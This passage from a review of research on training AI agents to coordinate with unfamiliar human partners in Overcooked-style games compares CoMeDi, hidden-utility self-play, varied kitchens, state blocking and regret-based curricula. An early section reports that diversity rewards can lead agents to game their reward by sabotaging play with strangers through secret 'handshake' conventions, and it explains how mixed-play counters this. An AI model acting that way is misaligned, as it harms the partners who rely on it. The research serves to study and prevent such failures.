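*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* introduces CoMeDi, a method that searches directly for different conventions. It trains pairs of agents one after another, and rewards each new pair for scoring well together and scoring badly when its agents play with those from the most compatible earlier pair.

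Lauffer and colleagues showed that rewards of this kind can lead to sabotage. In one form, agents use a "handshake" to recognise their usual partners. For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, where its usual partner picks it up. If a stranger leaves the plate there, the cook stops cooperating, even though the two might otherwise have worked well together.

CoMeDi discourages this sabotage with "mixed-play". Each practice game starts with a random mix of moves from the new pair playing together and moves from the new pair playing with an earlier pair. At a random moment, the new pair takes over, and from then on it earns reward for playing well. A cook can therefore no longer use a missed handshake to decide when to fail, and it loses reward if it responds with sabotage.

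The researchers tested mixed-play in a game where two players move along a line and try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. New agents trained without mixed-play stepped off in 16% of games with a partner from the earlier convention, while those trained with a moderate weight on mixed-play never did. Doubling that weight made the new agents follow the same path as the earlier convention in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play removes the variety that the method is meant to create.

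The researchers then trained one agent to imitate eight conventions in Coordination Ring while also playing well with itself. With 25 human partners, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version trained without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. Mixed-play therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement over self-play.

The researchers also estimated which convention each person was following. For 20 of the 25 people, the closest match was the first convention, which ordinary self-play had found. Nobody followed any single convention throughout, so the self-play agent probably struggled mostly because it couldn't cope when people departed from the convention it expected, rather than because it expected the wrong one. These estimates are rough because fewer than half of the situations in the games clearly belonged to one convention.

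### Partners who want something else

All the partners so far have the same goal of serving as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how training with such partners can fail in a kitchen that accepts either onion soup or tomato soup but has the tomatoes further away. Every partner in the fictitious co-play pool made onion soup, so the final agent learned only to fetch onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to it and spoiled the order.

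Hidden-utility self-play gives each training partner a private reward. The designer lists events, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and the algorithm gives each event a random weight. The partner maximises its private reward while the other player maximises the ordinary one. The algorithm discards partners that behave too much alike and trains the final agent with the rest. People scored higher with this agent than with agents from earlier methods, and rated it the most helpful.

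Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy a person might follow, there is a private reward that can account for it. But people adapt to their partners, so their policies are not fixed, and the designer still has to list the events people care about.

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, trained ten populations of agents, each with a different set of weights on the rewards for intermediate steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot. The final agent takes the action that gets the most votes from ten agents, one from each population. In one kitchen, this agent scored 131.4 when paired with unfamiliar programs, while an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play scored 26.8.

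Much of that gap comes from the voting. The researchers' baseline method scored 20.6 with a single agent and 67.4 with ten agents voting, even though the rewards were the same. Hidden-utility self-play, which didn't use voting, scored about the same as the single baseline agent in all three kitchens. Powell and colleagues did not test any of these agents with people, so their results don't contradict Yu and colleagues' human study.

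### A different kitchen every time

An agent that always practises in one kitchen can memorise a route, even if it trains with many partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tests whether varying the kitchen could replace varying the partner. It starts with a small game in which two players must go to different goal squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on a rule such as "I go up and you go down". That rule is often useless when the goals and starting positions change every game, so the players have to use their positions to decide who goes where. Agents trained with these changes scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly responsive player would have scored.

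The researchers then wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents in them by ordinary self-play. These agents worked with new partners in 100 new kitchens. Agents from fictitious co-play scored 0, as did agents from E3T, a method that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. Both methods had trained each agent in only one kitchen.

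In a study with 80 people, players scored higher with agents trained in varied kitchens than with those trained by fictitious co-play, but lower than with those trained by E3T. The E3T and fictitious co-play agents had an advantage because they had trained in the test kitchens. People found the agents trained in varied kitchens less frustrating and better at adapting, and collided with them least. The paper suggests that these agents may have delivered fewer soups because they got out of people's way and went along with poor strategies.

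Varied environments don't always prevent private conventions, so Zhang and colleagues combined varied environments with fictitious co-play. They trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens, saved each at an early, middle and late stage, and then trained a new agent with these saved versions, again across many kitchens. In their game with two goals, when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, the new agent scored about twice as much as agents trained only on varied environments.

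The cross-environment team had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety, but this had not worked well. Zhang and colleagues added a second task in which the agent predicts what the game will look like one step later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. Removing the task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

The trained agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, two pots needed more onions. With an expert partner, the agent dropped its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to help fill it. With a beginner, it was more likely to use the onion to complete the soup in the other pot.

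This agent got the highest scores in the study with 73 people, even though four of its five rivals had trained in the test kitchens. The varied kitchens and the prediction task may have mattered more than greater variety among its training partners, which probably doesn't explain the result. Its partners scored 0.299 on a measure of how much a pool's members differ in their choice of actions, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play's partners and 0.429 for CoMeDi's.

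### Partners who have to take a detour

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get some of the benefit of varied environments without changing the environment. Their algorithm picks a state from past games, such as one with a cook on a particular square, and penalises the training partner for coming close to it. The partner still earns reward for making soup, so it has to find another way to do so. The main agent plays half of its training games with a copy of itself and half with these partners. It earns the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

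Blocking the square in front of the plates would ruin the game, so the algorithm learns to avoid blocking squares like this. It estimates $\Delta V$, the expected reward lost by blocking a state, and picks states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. The coefficient $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every state is equally likely to be picked at first. By the end, a state whose blocking reduces the expected reward by 3 points is about one-twentieth as likely to be picked as a state whose blocking doesn't change it.

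The researchers first tried this on a game in which four agents must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, so private conventions are a serious problem. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with new ones. Fictitious co-play raised the score with new partners to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

State blocking also provides better evidence that agents can learn more from a less skilled team-mate. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents that trained only with copies of themselves averaged 38 with new partners. Agents that trained only with the hindered partners averaged 69, and those that trained with both averaged 168. The hindered partners differed from one another as well as being less efficient, so their variety may have helped more than their weakness.

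In a test with 40 people, state blocking got the highest scores in all five of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per soup. But the researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment, while they ran the official code for the earlier methods.

### Do the rankings agree?

Kang and colleagues also compared several methods in cross-play. These are the average scores with new partners in four kitchens:

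| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| **E3T** | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| **Varied kitchens** | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| **State blocking** | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Fictitious co-play beats training on varied kitchens in three of the four, but it did worse on average in the paper that introduced varied kitchens. Extra training can't explain fictitious co-play's better results here, because Kang and colleagues trained it for only 30 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the earlier paper.

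Even ordinary self-play gives inconsistent results across papers. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 10 with new partners, while Gessler and colleagues' averaged 138, although both sets of agents scored about 200 with their own partners. Details of the code can evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so ranking scores from different papers together would be misleading.

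In the human studies, people did better with agents trained by fictitious co-play than with agents trained by self-play, and better still with agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' combined method or by state blocking. Nobody has compared those last two methods with each other. Zhang and colleagues' human study also left out E3T, which had beaten training on varied kitchens in the earlier human study.

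### Choosing partners by regret

Most of these methods draw partners or kitchens roughly at random. A competitive curriculum is more efficient because an opponent looks for the agent's current weaknesses. If a designer copies this in a cooperative game by rewarding the partner for low scores, the partner learns to sabotage the game. The designer can avoid the most obvious kind of sabotage by instead choosing partners with whom the agent has high regret, which is the best score achievable with a partner minus the agent's actual score.

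Suppose an agent could train with any of three cooks:

| Partner | Agent's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert who goes clockwise** | 190 | 200 | 10 |
| **Slow cook who goes anticlockwise** | 60 | 140 | 80 |
| **Cook who blocks the plates** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always trained with the partner with whom it scores lowest, it would get the cook who blocks the plates and learn nothing. If it trains with the partner with whom its regret is highest, it gets the slow cook. Once the agent scores 135 with the slow cook, that regret falls to 5 and the expert becomes the better choice. The same rule works for choosing tasks, since an impossible kitchen has a regret of 0.

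*MAESTRO* used regret in competitive games. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied it to cooperative games in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They trained a model to generate cooperative partners, then froze it and searched for the partners it could produce with the highest regret. Because the search can't change the model, it is unlikely to produce partners that sabotage the team. When paired with people in Overcooked, the resulting agent did better than agents trained with earlier methods.

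Rational policy gradient, the method Lauffer and colleagues used to prevent sabotage, pairs each agent with a special training partner. The agent trains only to raise its own reward, so it never has a reason to lower its own score. The algorithm adjusts the training partner so that the agent learns to be a harder test for other agents.

Regret is hard to estimate because the best achievable score is usually unknown, and a poor estimate can make an impossible kitchen look promising. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* notes that an earlier attempt to design Overcooked kitchens automatically did not rule out impossible ones and produced agents that did poorly with new partners.

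High regret also doesn't guarantee that there is anything useful to learn. A cook who cooperates only after a secret handshake has very high regret, because an agent that knew the handshake could score 200. In the original lever game, a partner who always pulls lever 4 has a regret of 0.9, but a stranger can't know which lever to pull.

### Can self-play learn to drive among people?

The strongest evidence against pessimism about self-play comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human data. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded traffic with human drivers. In the simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

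This refutes the claim that agents need human data to deal with human behaviour. But the training differed from the self-play that failed in Overcooked. One policy controlled all the road users, but the researchers varied each driver's vehicle type and reward weights, so some drove more aggressively than others. Each agent therefore met many kinds of driver, much as in hidden-utility self-play.

Driving also leaves less room for private conventions than Hanabi. The map shows which way each lane runs, so agents don't have to agree on a side of the road, and a driver who is unsure what another driver will do can often slow down. Recorded traffic is an incomplete test of cooperation, because a car that replays a past journey can't give way or respond to a signal. A harder test would put the policy on the road with people who can react to it, at junctions where drivers have to work out who goes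 first.
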